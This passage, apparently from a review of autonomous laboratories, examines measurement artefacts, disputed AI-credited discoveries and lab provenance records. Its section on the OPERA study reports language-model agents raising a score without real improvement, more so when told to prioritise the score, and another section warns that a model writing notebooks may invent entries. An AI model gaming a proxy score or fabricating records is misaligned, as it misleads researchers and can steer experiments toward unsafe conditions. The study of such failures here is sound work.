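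The team also tested its best mixtures in other vessels. Its headline cost comes from four replicates in 2-millilitre tubes, so it does not depend on a lucky reading in the original screen. Other figures are less certain. In the small wells used for screening, one mixture made 0.72 grams of protein per litre, which the paper reports as 188% above the best earlier recipe. Its eight replicates had a standard deviation of 0.38, so the average could plausibly lie between 0.4 and 1.0, a gain of 60% to more than 300%. The value for the earlier recipe was also estimated from another laboratory's graph. Running both recipes on the same plates would have given a fairer comparison.

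### Errors that survive a repeat

A measurement artefact is a change in a reading that does not come from the property being measured. Averaging many repeats reduces random noise but does not remove a systematic artefact, because the artefact recurs every time.

| Artefact | Effect on the reading | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble in a well | Scatters light | A second reading after spinning the plate |
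| Evaporation at the plate's edge | Concentrates the sample | The same recipe at the edge and in the centre |
| Fluorescent impurity | Adds light that counts as product | A well without the ingredient that makes the product |
| Contamination from another sample | Adds someone else's product | Blank wells after strong samples |
| Instrument drift | Makes later experiments look better or worse | The same control in every round |

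For example, a 20-microlitre sample that loses 2 microlitres to evaporation becomes 11% more concentrated, so an instrument that draws a fixed volume from it would measure a 70% yield as 78%. *Modular Golden Gate Assembly of Linear DNA Templates for Cell-free Prototyping* (2023) tells users to seal the plate of 5-microlitre reactions with transparent foil because the plate reader measures it for five to eight hours. Sealing can also limit the oxygen that some reactions need.

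A closed loop tends to correct for random noise, because after a lucky reading the optimizer tries similar settings, gets ordinary results and lowers its estimate. With an artefact, similar settings often share the error, so repeated readings seem to confirm the false result. Suppose a reaction leaves a yellow by-product when it overheats, and the instrument measures yield by how much blue light the sample absorbs. The by-product also absorbs blue light, so the instrument would record it as extra yield and the optimizer would keep raising the temperature. A false gain can therefore lead the search towards more dangerous conditions.

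The software may also misread the output of an instrument that works correctly. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) notes that the score is often inferred from raw data, by fitting a physical model or, increasingly, by machine learning. A-Lab's X-ray diffraction analysis, for instance, depends on such inference.

Some measurements become unreliable at high values. In *RoboCulture* (2025), a robot grew yeast and estimated its density from how much light the culture blocked. The exponential growth looked linear because the amount of light blocked stops rising in proportion to the number of cells once a culture is dense. An optimizer that scored cultures this way would underrate the densest ones.

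### Failed readings in real campaigns

An artefact can also make a good result look bad. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that set up and supervised Bayesian optimization on real equipment. In one campaign, the optimizer mixed ethanol with a detergent, and a camera measured the contact angle, the angle at which a droplet meets the surface under it. The target was 65°, and the program recorded every failed measurement as 180°, the worst possible value.

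The first failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the equipment could not prepare. After receiving 180° for it, the optimizer kept its next eight suggestions below 20% ethanol. Two later failures came from mixtures with 30 to 36% ethanol, which the equipment could make and which were close to the best results so far. A backlight had shifted slightly, so the software could not find the droplet's outline, and the false 180° readings moved the search away from this region.

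The experimentalist found the shifted light, and nobody told the agent about it, although the paper's abstract credits the agent with identifying and correcting the measurement failure. When the agent reviewed the results, it recognised that a failed measurement should count as missing data, not as a bad result. It proposed a new campaign that would reuse the 18 valid measurements, retry a failed reading up to twice and leave it out if it still failed. Retrying would not have helped with a misplaced light, and the next five experiments had no failures, so they did not test the retry rule.

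The best angle improved from 71.4° to 67.8°. The agent concluded that 65° was probably out of reach with these two ingredients and recommended replicates, which was sensible because the last improvement was only 0.3° and came from a single experiment.

In the same team's work on a flow reactor, the first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, and the software marked the analysis as valid. An optimizer that receives only the yield cannot tell whether the reaction failed or the software missed the product's signal. When the operator asked, the agent examined the raw spectrum and found only background where the signal should have been, so the zero was probably real. The system was also set to stop after five such results in a row, since a streak would suggest a broken instrument.

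Differences in how a laboratory handles its samples can also be mistaken for differences between recipes. Ginkgo's reactions usually incubated for 20 hours, but some took up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and some plates had 6 hours with shaking. From the fourth round on, Smith and colleagues gave GPT-5 the actual incubation times, along with reagent lot numbers and liquid-handling errors. Delley and colleagues suggest that optimizers could use similar records, including how long a plate stood unsealed and where each sample sat on it.

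Even when the readings are accurate, the data an optimizer collects can be misleading. In the last round at Ginkgo, mixtures with spermidine, a cheap additive, made about twice as much protein as those without it (a median of 0.253 against 0.131 grams per litre). But GPT-5 chose which mixtures contained spermidine, and it may have added it mostly to recipes that were already good. Only three of the six best mixtures had it. The team called such patterns plausible but said they needed further experiments.

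### How often agents follow a misleading score

*OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language-model agents raise a score without improving the experiment, using three simulated optical tasks. In beam shaping, the agent changes a mask that turns a laser beam into a target pattern. In structured-light reconstruction, it projects patterns onto an object and works out the object's height from camera images. In interferometry, it shifts the phase of light waves and reconstructs a phase map from the resulting fringes.

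The true answer is known in a simulation, so the researchers could keep three quantities separate. The first is the score the agent sees. The second is a set of physical checks, which they call residuals, such as the amount of light outside the intended region. Software calculates these from data available during the experiment. The third is the true performance, measured against a reference the agent never sees. The researchers counted a false gain when the score rose by more than its measurement tolerance but the true performance did not improve by more than its own tolerance.

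Some agents received only the score, while others also received the checks. In half of the trials, the agent was told simply to choose the next valid step, and in the other half it was told to prioritise an immediate increase in the score. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max took part in the full comparison, and Claude Opus 4.7 was tested on a smaller set. Of 7,560 planned decisions on 90 problems, 7,486 were valid.

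| Instruction | False gains, score only (%) | False gains, score and physical checks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid step | 23.6 | 0.9 |
| Prioritise the score | 39.0 | 1.9 |

The false gains came from what the score left out. In beam shaping, the score could rise while light spilled outside the target area. In structured-light reconstruction, the measured area could grow without adding valid height measurements. False gains were less common in interferometry, where a better fit to the fringes usually meant a better phase map. The difference between the two kinds of feedback persisted when the researchers varied the tolerances and when they turned the model's reasoning on or off.

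Separate checks worked better than a combined one. In another test, the false-gain rate was 39.5% with the score alone, 11.6% when the researchers added all the violations into one number, and 2.3% when the agent saw each check separately. The researchers also compared each of the agents' choices with five alternatives. In structured-light reconstruction, agents with only the score picked the most useful action 2% of the time, far below the 17% expected from random choice. With the checks, they picked it 34% of the time.

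The checks also helped agents finish the tasks. On 270 further problems, agents with the checks reached the target and stayed there in 75.8% of cases, compared with 33.9 to 60.1% for four simpler strategies. One of these strategies used numbers that looked like the checks but were unrelated to the experiment, so extra data alone does not explain the benefit. The advantage was much smaller against stronger methods. Constrained Bayesian optimization used about as much of the experimental budget as the agents did under familiar conditions and 2.6% more under altered ones, and its final results were slightly better.

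A fixed rule that used the same checks without a language model came within 1% of the agents' overall budget. Much of the saving therefore seems to come from the checks.

These percentages depend on how much the researchers' scores left out, and the same team designed the checks that measured those omissions. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often false gains occur in chemistry or biology laboratories. In a new experiment, the checks would miss any important artefact that people had not anticipated.

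Xu and colleagues also tried protocols from the simulations on three real instruments, but the agents received no feedback from the instruments. In structured-light reconstruction, the team ran six paired repeats on each of three set-ups. In the main set-up, the transferred protocol needed 60.0% of the projection budget on average, against 95.8% for a standard method. The other two tasks had no comparable repeated test. In beam shaping, the spots were wider on the real instrument than in the simulation (0.67 against 0.59 of a standard optical width, with a target of 0.50). In interferometry, the image closely matched its reference. The hardware tests show that the protocols run on real instruments, but the team compared false gains only in simulation.

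### Defences and their costs

Replicates are the simplest defence against random noise, but they leave room for fewer mixtures. A full plate in the GPT-5 project held 78 mixtures in four copies each, instead of 312 single ones. *Machine learning-led semi-automated medium optimization reveals salt as key for flaviolin production*, a study of a bacterial pigment, describes a good way to choose the number of replicates. The team filled a plate with 48 copies of one growth medium and found that three or four copies usually kept the variation below 10%.

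To measure an error, a replicate has to repeat the step that causes it. *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026) describes a robot that mixed dyes to match a target colour. After the campaign, the researchers took ten new camera frames of the plate, which gave 210 readings of 21 wells. These readings reduce random camera noise, but they cannot show whether the robot would mix the same colour twice, because all ten readings of each well measured the same mixture.

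Selecting among replicates causes a further problem. *BioMARS 2.0* reports cell-culture scores from whichever pair of replicate plates agreed best. This removes plates with obvious faults, but it also understates the noise, and two plates can agree because they share an artefact. One algorithm got its highest score of the campaign, 0.974, in the first round, when its average was only 0.435. Its best scores in the next two rounds were 0.897 and 0.949. This drop is what one would expect if the first score was partly luck, but it doesn't prove that it was.

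The spread between replicates also shows whether an optimum exists. *Optimizing atrio‐ventricular delay in pacemakers using potentially implantable physiological biomarkers* fitted a curve to blood-pressure readings taken at different pacemaker timings. When noise overwhelms the signal, half of the fitted curves are upside down and easy to reject, but the other half appear to show a real optimum.

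Controls inside the loop can catch systematic errors. The pigment team included its original medium in every round, and the results stayed within the expected 10% over five to six rounds, which is good evidence against drift. But a control can only catch an error if it contains whatever might cause it. Ginkgo put purified protein standards on every plate, but those wells received none of the variable ingredients, so they could not show whether an ingredient was itself fluorescent. A reading before incubation would help detect this.

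Negative controls test whether a system can report that nothing happened. *Autonomous closed-loop mechanistic investigation of molecular electrochemistry via automation* describes a system that looked for a particular reaction mechanism. When the researchers gave it acetonitrile, which does not react with the catalyst, the system correctly stopped after its first stage. Known samples can also reveal liquid-handling errors. *Construction of a Calibration Curve for Lycopene on a Liquid-Handling Platform*, by a team at the London Biofoundry, compared each well's intended dilution with the dilution implied by its reading, which revealed errors plate by plate. Each control takes a place that could have been used to test another candidate.

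A second measurement method, or assay, helps if it fails for different reasons. A bubble may distort the readings of two optical methods, but it would not affect the weight of the purified product. *Gate-set evaluation metrics for closed-loop optimal control on nitrogen-vacancy center ensembles* optimized control pulses for a diamond-based quantum device using one quality measure at a time, then scored each result with the others. Smith and colleagues also used a gel that separates proteins by size to confirm that one of their best mixtures made the fluorescent protein they had optimized for. The same mixture made only six of twelve other proteins in amounts visible on the gel. The optimizer had found a good mixture for the protein it measured, but other proteins may need different mixtures.

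A second assay is often slower or noisier than the first. In the pacemaker study, an alternative sensor gave estimates about twice as uncertain as those from blood pressure, so it would need about four times as many readings for the same precision. Laboratories can limit the extra work by running the second assay only on the leading candidates.

Noise-aware selection rules reduce the damage from lucky readings without extra experiments. A common rule favours settings that the model predicts will beat the best result so far. If that result came from a recipe with a true yield of 60% that happened to measure 76%, a recipe with a true yield of 65% looks like a failure. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2017) presents a rule that treats the true value of each past result as uncertain. The rule outperformed existing methods in noisy simulations,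 and the team also used it in two experiments at Facebook, neither of which involved a laboratory.

Such rules need a realistic estimate of the noise, and they don't replace better measurements. In noise-free simulations for *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties*, an optimizer needed fewer than 100 samples to beat 10,000 random ones. It performed worse with noise, though it still beat random search. Noise-aware rules also can't correct an artefact that shifts every repeat in the same direction.

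A withheld reference is a trusted measurement that the optimizer never receives, so the search cannot adapt to its errors. The final camera readings in the dye experiment served this purpose, although they came from the same plate. In a real laboratory, unlike a simulation, someone has to make the reference measurement, and the most trustworthy methods are usually expensive. A laboratory could use such a method to measure the final candidates, plus a few random ones to check whether the optimizer's score still follows the reference. If researchers use the results to choose the next experiments, the reference becomes part of the score and they need a new reference.

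## How far AI-proposed discoveries hold up

Even if an instrument reading passes every check, it may not support what the laboratory announces. A laboratory that announces a new material or enzyme is usually making four claims: it has identified the sample correctly, nobody had made or found it before, it is useful, and others can repeat the result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a chemist can identify a powder correctly without knowing that someone else made it decades ago.

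Misidentifying a compound is also a safety problem because people look up hazards by a compound's name. Anyone who makes a larger batch of a mislabelled compound will rely on the wrong toxicity and stability data.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The team chose its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. These were compounds that the database marked as theoretical and that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable.

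Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders for each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and measured the products by X-ray diffraction. Two other models interpreted the measurements. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm suggested another recipe. The laboratory tried 353 recipes, and about 30% produced their target.

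Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each of the A-Lab team's 43 compounds, including two made with human help, and concluded that none was new. In seven, the target made up less than half of the powder. Among the other 36, they found four kinds of problem, often more than one per compound.

| Problem | Compounds affected (of 36) |
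|---|---|
| The predicted structure fits the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| No evidence that the metal atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound was already in a database of known crystals | 3 |

### How a known crystal can pass for a new one

The problem with two thirds of the compounds concerns how their atoms are arranged. A crystal containing two metals is ordered if the metals occupy fixed, alternating positions, and disordered if they are scattered at random over those positions. The calculations behind the Materials Project need a definite atom at every position, so the database contains only ordered structures. The ordered version of a compound can therefore appear in the database as an undiscovered material even when chemists already know the disordered version.

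X-ray diffraction can often distinguish the two. Layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly only at angles where the waves from successive layers arrive in step. Bragg's law gives the condition as

2*d* sin θ = λ

where *d* is the distance over which the layers repeat, λ is the wavelength and 2θ is the angle at which the detector records a peak. In the ordered form of Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>, one of the A-Lab's targets, layers containing both magnesium and nickel alternate with layers containing only magnesium, so the pattern repeats every 4.2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). In the disordered form, all the layers have the same average mixture and the pattern repeats every 2.1 ångströms. At a common wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, both forms give a peak near 43°, but only the ordered form gives another near 21°.

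The extra peak is weak because the waves from neighbouring layers mostly cancel at that angle. Its strength depends on how much the layers differ in their number of electrons. In a rough estimate that counts only the metals, the two kinds of layer average 20 and 12 electrons per atom, so the extra peak is about 6% as strong as the main one, from ((20 − 12) / (20 + 12))². Tin and antimony, with 50 and 51 electrons, would give an extra peak of about 0.002% in the same arrangement, which a routine scan would not detect.

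For Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>, Leeman and colleagues found no peak near 21°, and the structure file the A-Lab team had used described a disordered structure. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the crystal's repeat distance shrinks from 4.214 to 4.172 ångströms as nickel replaces magnesium. The A-Lab's value of 4.203 corresponds to about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe. The sample therefore probably had the intended composition, but it belonged to a series chemists had studied for years.

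Five lead–antimony oxides were harder to judge. The predicted pattern for one, which also contains tin, is almost identical to that of a disordered compound reported in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues could explain the data with that compound and tin dioxide, so they saw no reason to assume a new material. The five oxides are related to Naples Yellow, a pigment with variants used in ancient Egypt. The A-Lab's selection rules excluded mercury and arsenic as toxic but allowed lead.

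### The 2026 correction

In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* on 19 January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36. The other four were inconclusive because known compounds could produce similar patterns. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

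The correction also changes the claim of novelty. The team now says it meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets, but says the recipe-writing models had not used those reports.

The two groups could both be right about most of the compounds. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces the target or a partly disordered version of it, because the calculations cannot represent disorder. Leeman and colleagues regard the same sample as a known material. The A-Lab's rule is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a compound without being given its recipe, but it is not a good basis for claiming a discovery, and readers in 2023 had good reason to understand "novel" in its ordinary sense.

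Leeman and colleagues and the A-Lab team still disagree about whether some of the targets formed. Leeman and colleagues considered half of the fits too poor to prove anything, whereas the corrected paper reports that each of its 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily only if the target is included. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs and did not claim that their own fits were final. The A-Lab team had the original data but was checking its own work, although reviewers assessed the new analysis. That analysis also used the original X-ray measurements, so it cannot determine details that X-rays do not reveal, such as the order of tin and antimony.

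The article's one-line summary still gives the old figure of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, so a person or language model that reads only this line will repeat a claim the team has withdrawn.

The A-Lab's experiments tested only which compounds formed, so they provide no evidence that any of them is useful.

### Cheaper protein from GPT-5 and Ginkgo

The main claim of the GPT-5 project at Ginkgo was a cheaper recipe for making a fluorescent test protein by cell-free synthesis, which uses DNA, smaller ingredients and lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) instead of living cells. Smith and colleagues report a cost of $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best earlier recipe.

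The six rounds that GPT-5 designed account for 29,527 of the project's 36,000 mixtures, but the paper's counts for the individual rounds add up to 28,008.

Smith and colleagues calculated the $698 per gram baseline from another laboratory's paper, which reported a mixture that cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams of protein per litre. They used the same ingredient prices for their own recipe. The cost of each recipe breaks down as follows, with the rounded values calculated from the published ones.

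| | Earlier recipe | GPT-5 project |
|---|---|---|
| Lysate and DNA, per litre | about $1,530 | about $1,200 |
| Other ingredients, per litre | about $145 | about $80 |
| Total per litre | $1,676 | about $1,280 |
| Protein per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

Lysate and DNA account for about five-sixths of the saving per litre, but GPT-5 did not choose their doses. The standard protocol set lysate at 25% of the volume, compared with 30% in the earlier recipe, and used about 40% less DNA. GPT-5 chose the other ingredients, and its mixtures may account for much of the 27% higher yield. Without that increase, the smaller doses would have saved less per gram.

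Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that the fourth round brought the biggest improvement. But Ginkgo's staff had improved the lysate and the DNA before that round, and GPT-5 had gained internet access, data-analysis tools and a copy of the paper it was trying to beat. Michael Jewett, who led the earlier work, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own and said it was hard to know how much his published results had helped. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* also concludes that the gains are hard to attribute. Making both recipes with the same lysate and DNA, at the same doses, would show how much the mixture itself contributed.

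Other evidence suggests that GPT-5 did more than copy. Before it had access to Jewett's paper, it suggested replacing an expensive group of ingredients with cheaper ones, a substitution central to his own cost saving. Only two of its 480 plates had basic design errors, although both passed the software check. In one, the mixtures exceeded the 20-microlitre volume, and in the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells.

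The savings may not carry over to other conditions. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in 2-millilitre tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells used for screening, where a gram would cost about $4,400. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one cell-free system. A March 2026 copy of the paper carries a notice that it has not been peer reviewed. All of its authors are current or former employees of Ginkgo or OpenAI, which paid for the work.

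### Anthropic's enzyme claim

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, announced a discovery from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the find to Claude agents working "with only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an unusual repeated sequence in DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

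According to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report republished by Scripps News, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase.

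Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. The researchers have not determined what the sequences do, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved, called the results very interesting but said they do not demonstrate gene editing.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian-language summary of a New York Times report, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago, using the same experimental data as Anthropic. He had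 uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript to Claude and worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

These statements do not establish who found the system first. A literature search cannot find an unpublished manuscript, so Anthropic may not have known of any earlier work even if Mestre's account is correct. His dated drafts could show when he made the finding. Determining whether they influenced Claude would require records of the training data and of what the agents read during the search.

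The agreement between the two findings makes the pattern more likely to be real if the agents worked independently of Mestre, but it is much weaker evidence if his drafts influenced the model. Even independent searches could share a mistake, because both used the same experimental data.

### The base rate

Searches like this one examine many candidates, few of which are likely to be what the searchers want. Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 candidates, of which 2%, or 20, really have the desired property. Its test detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag

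- 0.80 × 20 = 16 true candidates
- 0.05 × 980 = 49 false ones

Only 16 of the 65 hits, about 25%, are real, even though the test correctly rejects about 95% of the candidates that lack the property. The share of real hits depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of tested candidates that have the property.

| True candidates in 1,000 | True hits | False hits | Share of hits that are real |
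|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 49.9 | 3% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

Testing more candidates does not improve the share of hits that are true. With 100,000 candidates and a base rate of 2%, the laboratory would have 1,600 true hits and 4,900 false ones. If agents widen the search to less promising candidates, the base rate falls and so does the share. At a 2% base rate, cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share from 25% to 62%, while detecting every true candidate would raise it only to 29%.

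Retesting the hits takes far fewer resources than the first test because it covers 65 candidates instead of 1,000. If the second test is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, about 13 true hits and 2 or 3 false ones will pass, so 84% of the remaining hits will be real. But the two tests together will miss about 7 of the 20 true candidates.

The two tests' errors may not be independent. If half of the false hits come from an artefact that affects both tests, such as a fluorescent impurity, about 26 false hits will pass the second test and only a third of the hits that pass will be real. The second test therefore needs to measure something different from the first, and the laboratory also has to allow for selection bias.

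Laboratories seldom know their base rate, but they can measure a test's sensitivity and false-positive rate by including known positives and negatives among the candidates. If the test flags 10 of 100 known negatives, the false-positive rate is probably nearer 10% than 5%. At 10%, there would be 98 false hits alongside the 16 true ones.

### What each claim needs

| Claim | Confirmation | Evidence that is too weak alone |
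|---|---|---|
| The sample is what the laboratory believes it is | A pure sample, a second kind of measurement, and a check that no known substance explains the data | A good fit to one X-ray pattern |
| It is new | A stated difference from the closest known material and a search up to the day of the announcement | Absence from one database |
| It is useful | A side-by-side comparison with the best alternative, in the conditions of use | A comparison with another laboratory's published figure |
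| Others can repeat it | A result from a different laboratory using its own materials | Repeats on the same robot |

Leeman and colleagues stress that chemists identifying a new material should try to prove themselves wrong. If a synthesis starts with three elements, they should test whether leftover starting materials or known compounds of those elements could explain the X-ray pattern. Measuring the elements in the sample helps, but it gives only an average over the whole powder. An unreacted mixture of three parts magnesium oxide and one part nickel oxide contains the same elements in the same proportions as Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>. The sample therefore needs to be nearly pure, and the A-Lab's threshold of 50% was too low to support a claim of discovery. When X-rays cannot distinguish two arrangements of atoms, neutron diffraction sometimes can, because neutrons scatter from the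 nuclei instead of the electrons.

A search for earlier work has to cover disordered versions of a compound as well as its exact structure. The A-Lab team removed compositions that appeared in a set of recipes from more than 24,000 publications or in a standard handbook, but still missed earlier reports. Leeman and colleagues report that three of the A-Lab compounds also entered the literature between the date of the reference data and publication.

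The tests needed to show that a discovery is useful depend on its intended use. For Anthropic's enzyme, researchers would have to show that the system changes DNA in living cells and no longer does so when they disable the enzyme. For a battery material, they would have to measure how well it conducts ions or stores charge.

A laboratory should confirm a compound's identity before anyone makes a larger batch, because the hazard review depends on it. It can settle later whether the compound is new and useful. If the compound is new, there are no published safety data, so the laboratory needs to run its own thermal tests.

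## Records, data integrity and reproducibility

Another laboratory can repeat an experiment, or work out why it failed, only if it knows exactly what the first laboratory did. In manual work, the chemist may remember details that nobody wrote down, such as a bottle that looked cloudy or a sample that stood on the bench over lunch. In an autonomous laboratory, often nobody is watching, so the record has to include all of these details.

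### What a complete record holds

The record of where a result came from is its provenance. For an automated experiment, it should include these items:

| Item | Example | What the laboratory cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample identity | Plate barcode and well position | Match a reading to a sample |
| Reagent lots | Supplier, batch number, date opened | Find every experiment that used a bad bottle |
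| Calibration | Result of the last balance check | Correct the readings of an instrument that drifted |
| Commands and device states | "Heat to 60 °C" and the measured temperature | Distinguish a bad plan from a faulty machine |
| Raw data | The whole spectrum as well as the yield | Repeat the analysis with a better method |
| Failed runs | Each aborted run and its cause | Calculate a failure rate |
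| Model version and prompt | Exact model identifier, instructions and settings | Investigate why an agent chose an experiment |
| Decisions and reasons | Who or what approved a step, and why | Separate a person's choices from an agent's |

Laboratories easily miss some of these items. *Toward Reliable and Reproducible Research in Organic Photocatalysis by Carbon Nitride* notes that reagent impurities and instrument faults are hard to recognise as causes of an irreproducible result. Raw data often stay unpublished, as the chemists who disputed the A-Lab's discoveries found.

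Detailed machine-readable records of experiments are older than language models. In *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (2010), Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues report recording the work of Adam, the yeast-genetics robot, in formal logic.

### Tracing one odd result

A provenance graph links the items in the record. PROV-O, a standard World Wide Web Consortium vocabulary, has three main kinds of node: entities (such as a sample or a file), activities (such as heating) and agents (people or programs). The links show which activity used or produced each entity.

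Suppose an optimizer expects a yield of 62% from sample 212, and the instrument reports 88%. A chemist follows the links backwards from the result:

1. The same analysis script calculated the yields of all the other samples.
2. The instrument passed its calibration that morning, and the raw data look normal.
3. The temperature log shows that the vial peaked 6 °C higher than similar vials.
4. The robot dispensed the correct volume of reagent.
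5. The reagent came from a stock solution that the robot had prepared at 02:10. The recipe called for 12.1 grams of solid, but the balance recorded 24.2.
6. The command log contains the same weighing command twice, eight seconds apart. The connection had dropped, and the software had sent the command again.

The solution was therefore twice as concentrated as its label stated. The chemist follows the links forwards from the bottle and finds 31 other samples made from it. The optimizer has the wrong concentration for all of them, and they were also more dangerous than the approved protocol implied. If the reaction releases 100 kilojoules per mole, as in the section on runaways, then without cooling the temperature would rise by about 111 °C at 2 moles per litre, compared with about 56 °C at 1 mole per litre. Reviewing the protocol would not have revealed the error, because the protocol was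 correct.

Someone still has to correct the 32 entries and everything the optimizer inferred from them. *Knowledge Engineering in Chemistry* describes software that stores such dependencies and, when one source changes, updates whatever depends on it. Bai, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) use a graph to connect separate laboratories in *A dynamic knowledge graph approach to distributed self-driving laboratories*. According to *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, their graph records the provenance of each experimental cycle but gives limited detail on the exact timing of operations. In this example, that timing exposed the repeated command.

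### How automation damages data

If someone loads a 96-well plate rotated 180 degrees, the software records the reading from well H12 as A1 and assigns every result to the wrong sample. A blank in one corner would reveal the error unless the opposite corner is also blank. Two swapped plates are harder to detect because each gives plausible readings. Scanning each plate's barcode at every instrument prevents most swaps.

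A robot can also fail without reporting an error. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) examines the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost liquid-handling robot that many universities use. The OT-2 has no sensor to confirm that a pipette tip has drawn up liquid, so its log can show a completed transfer when the tip held air. Robots that cost $100,000 to $300,000 can compare the pressure in each tip with an expected curve.

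The team added a webcam and a program trained to recognize normal pipetting. In live tests with five repeats each, the system caught a missing tip every time and an incomplete transfer of red or yellow dye three times out of five, but it never caught an incomplete transfer of water. When a vision-language model checked every well, the system caught all the dye failures but only one of the five with water, which is as clear as many other laboratory liquids.

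Setty and colleagues also found errors in published code. They took 11 protocols from Opentrons' tutorials and library as correct examples, but two reused pipette tips in a way that broke the test's rules.

Another problem is that the robot's clock and the computer's typically differed by about 25 seconds. If a robot fills a well every 10 seconds, leaving that difference uncorrected would match each camera image to a well two or three places away from the correct one. The team's software measures the difference at the start of every run.

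An instrument that names every output file "results.csv" can overwrite Monday's data with Tuesday's. Laboratories can prevent this by giving each file a unique name and using storage that does not allow overwriting. They can also store a hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone alters the file, its new hash will not match the stored one.

People sometimes discard failed runs because they seem uninformative. Suppose a robot starts 100 runs, 40 abort, and 54 of the other 60 make the product. The success rate is 90% among completed runs but 54% among all runs. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that leaving out failed attempts inflates reported reliability. Discarding aborted runs also removes evidence of near misses, which laboratories already record poorly.

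A language model that writes the laboratory notebook may fill gaps with what normally happens. If the protocol specifies 30 minutes at 37 °C, the model may write that the plate incubated for 30 minutes, even if a jam left it there for 50. This risk follows from how language models write, but how often it occurs in laboratories is unclear. An invented entry looks like a true one, and an agent that reads the notebook later may treat it as data. It is safer to have ordinary software copy times, temperatures and amounts from the device logs and let the model add only comments, labelled as its own.

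### How errors add up

If each step of a 50-step protocol succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole protocol succeeds about 60% of the time (0.99<sup>50</sup>).

| Success rate per step | All 50 steps correct | All 200 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

The more failures a laboratory records, the less they damage its data. If a robot completes each step correctly 99% of the time and the laboratory records no failures, about 40 of every 100 samples are wrong and look like the rest. With the same robot and a log that flags nine out of ten failed steps, the laboratory can set aside every flagged sample. About 64 samples remain, and 95% of them are correct.

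These figures are rough because, like errors in written protocols, real failures are probably not independent.

### A framework for auditable laboratories

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, which a team based mainly in Shanghai published in October 2026, proposes a record that links every action to its cause. For example, if an agent wants to heat a vial to 80 °C, the system would record up to six kinds of event:

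1. **Proposal:** the agent requests the temperature.
2. **Gate:** the safety check approves or blocks the request and gives a reason.
3. **Dispatch:** the system sends the command.
4. **Acknowledgement:** the heater accepts it.
5. **Completion:** the heater reaches a stable 80 °C.
6. **Compensation:** if something fails, the system takes a corrective action, such as cooling the vial.

The system saves the proposal and the gate's decision before it sends a command. Each command carries a unique key so that the system can recognise duplicates, which would have prevented the double weighing in the example above. The record also includes both the device's own time and the time on a central clock, because messages may not arrive in the order the events happened.

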